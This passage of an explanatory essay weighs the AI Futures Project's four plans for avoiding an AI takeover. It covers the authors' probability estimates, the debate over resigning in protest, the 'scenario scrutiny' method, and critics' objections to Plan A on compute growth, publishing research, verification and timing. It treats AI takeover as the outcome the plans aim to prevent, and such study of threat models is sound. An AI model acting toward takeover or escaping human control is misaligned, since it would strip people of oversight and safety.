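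Greenblatt puts most of the effort into the less favourable plans, yet he helped to write *AI 2040*, which recommends the most favourable one. The positions are compatible because they answer different questions. *AI 2040* advises American policymakers, who could propose a treaty. A safety researcher deciding how to spend the next year has little influence over whether two presidents negotiate one, but may be able to make a rushed, poorly supported project less dangerous.

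Greenblatt's estimates also make the less favourable plans look more worthwhile than his co-authors' do. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt gives a 55 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while Kokotajlo gives 10 percent. All the authors' estimates for Plan A are between 70 and 81 percent. Moving 5 points of probability from D to A would therefore raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by at most 1.3 points on Greenblatt's estimates and at least 3 on Kokotajlo's. Raising D's success rate by 5 points would have the same benefit on Greenblatt's estimates, but on Kokotajlo's the rate would have to double from 10 to 20 percent.

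Working on both kinds of plan is harder if one undermines the other. Scott Alexander argues that this is happening, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. "SURA" is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy that calls on worried employees to quit and on worried companies and countries to stop even if their rivals continue. Alexander supports a global pause but does not expect one. If the race goes on, he would rather have companies full of people who care about alignment, and he thinks such futures make up a large share of those in which humanity succeeds. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks people who quit while raising the alarm clearly have an effect, though he adds that the practical differences are smaller than they look.

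By Lifland's figures, if the resignations lowered Plan D's success rate by one percentage point, they would have to move at least 0.8 percentage points of probability from D to A to make up for it. Nobody has measured either effect, and a single resignation could have very little of both. Still, neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to only one of them.

Some measures would help in several plans. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. One of its proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants. It also proposes reserving perhaps 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety work that outsiders can see. The group expects these rules to slow China too, because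 Chinese companies would have fewer advanced American models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal. In a race, the rules would move the United States from Plan D towards C+, and a president could build on them if China later agreed to a deal.

### Writing out how a policy would succeed

In the AI Futures Project's method, "scenario scrutiny", someone proposing a policy writes a detailed and plausible account of how it succeeds, and looks for the steps that are hard to write. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when people spell out what they would involve. The group thinks the test is rare because supporters of a policy don't want to discover its problems, and because testing a rival's policy takes a lot of work for little gain.

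Writing a plan out as a scenario can expose steps it lacks. In Plan C, the president regulates AI and reaches an understanding with China, so the writer has to describe how China checks that America is complying. If American data centres stay closed to inspectors, the writer has no believable way to continue. The plan needs a means of verification that both governments would accept, and officials can start developing that years before any summit. In Plan A, the group similarly had to explain what happens to chips that inspectors never find.

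However, passing the test is weak evidence that a policy would work. The writer decides what counts as plausible and can have the president make whatever wise decisions the plot needs. Detail also makes success easier to imagine without making it more likely, as the experiments on imagined events found. The method is better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones, and it exposes only the problems the writer thinks of. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that none of its plans has the government simply take over the AI companies. The reader thinks this quite likely if AI becomes the main issue in an election, since American governments have nationalised businesses before and once banned alcohol.

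### Objections to Plan A

Plan A holds back algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has computing power equal to about 280 million Nvidia H100 chips when the deal begins, and the scenario has 60 billion by 2034, more than 200 times as many. If somebody then discovered a much better algorithm, it could run on all of this hardware. One critic in the LessWrong discussion would therefore restrict chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A member of the group behind Plan A replied that this was one of about five plans that can compete with it.

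The growth in chips helps verification in one way. If a government hid 1 percent of the world's computing power in 2029 and could not add to it, its hidden share would fall to about 0.005 percent by 2034. But the group's main argument, that people can switch data centres off, gets weaker over time. By 2035 in the scenario, AI and robots do about 85 percent of the work by value. Switching off the data centres would shut down most of the economy, so a government might hesitate even with good reason to do it.

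Critics also worry about publishing nearly all AI research. One LessWrong commenter fears that researchers will find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wants governments to restrict AI knowledge much as they restricted research on radar and nuclear weapons, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. A reader of *AI 2040* added on the Alignment Forum that publication conflicts with protection against hacking and can't be reversed. The second objection is awkward for the plan because reversibility is one of its principles.

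One reply was that secrecy could wreck the deal, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it and neither could tell whether the other was doing so. A member of the group said that restricting what researchers may tell one another would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI is safe. As for whether superintelligence could be built with little computing power, a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that breakthroughs needing far less than the leading systems use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. But even if such breakthroughs are rare, one could still occur during the more than ten years that the plan has to get through without one.

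Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo answered that his team was aiming for careful analysis, and hoped that more politically skilled people would turn it into something persuasive. Alexander offers the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The existing US-China channel for AI incidents falls far short of letting each country inspect the other's data centres.

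Timing may be a bigger political problem than greed. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, after a presidential election fought largely over AI. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the winner of that election would take office. If that happens, a president who did everything the plan asks could still be too late. This possibility makes the domestic proposals more urgent than they appear in the scenario. At the same hearing, he asked for the leading laboratories to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to around 10 percent.

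Other critics object that the numbers are invented. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could grow by 50 percent in one year, and notes that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The group admits that its economic figures are uncertain. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates for the plans, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

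His conclusion holds even if the figures are far off. The most pessimistic author gives Plan A a 70 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, and the most optimistic gives Plan D 55 percent, so none of them would reverse the ranking. But they are colleagues who chose to write this plan together, and people who think ordinary institutions can manage AI would probably give D a much higher figure. The advice on where to put effort is less robust than the ranking because it depends on how likely each plan is and how much anyone can improve a race. The authors' estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of two for D and five for A.

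Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The industry adopted it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it missed the target. A widely read forecast of an AI race could work the same way, by convincing each company that its rivals will not stop. The AI Futures Project hopes for the opposite effect and writes that something good "can happen" if enough people advocate it.

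A president who reads that Plan A has a 3 to 15 percent chance might decide not to propose the deal. That would be a mistake, because the president needs to know how likely China would be to accept if America made the offer and opened its data centres to inspection. That chance could be far higher than 15 percent if the published odds mainly reflect doubt that any president will make the offer.
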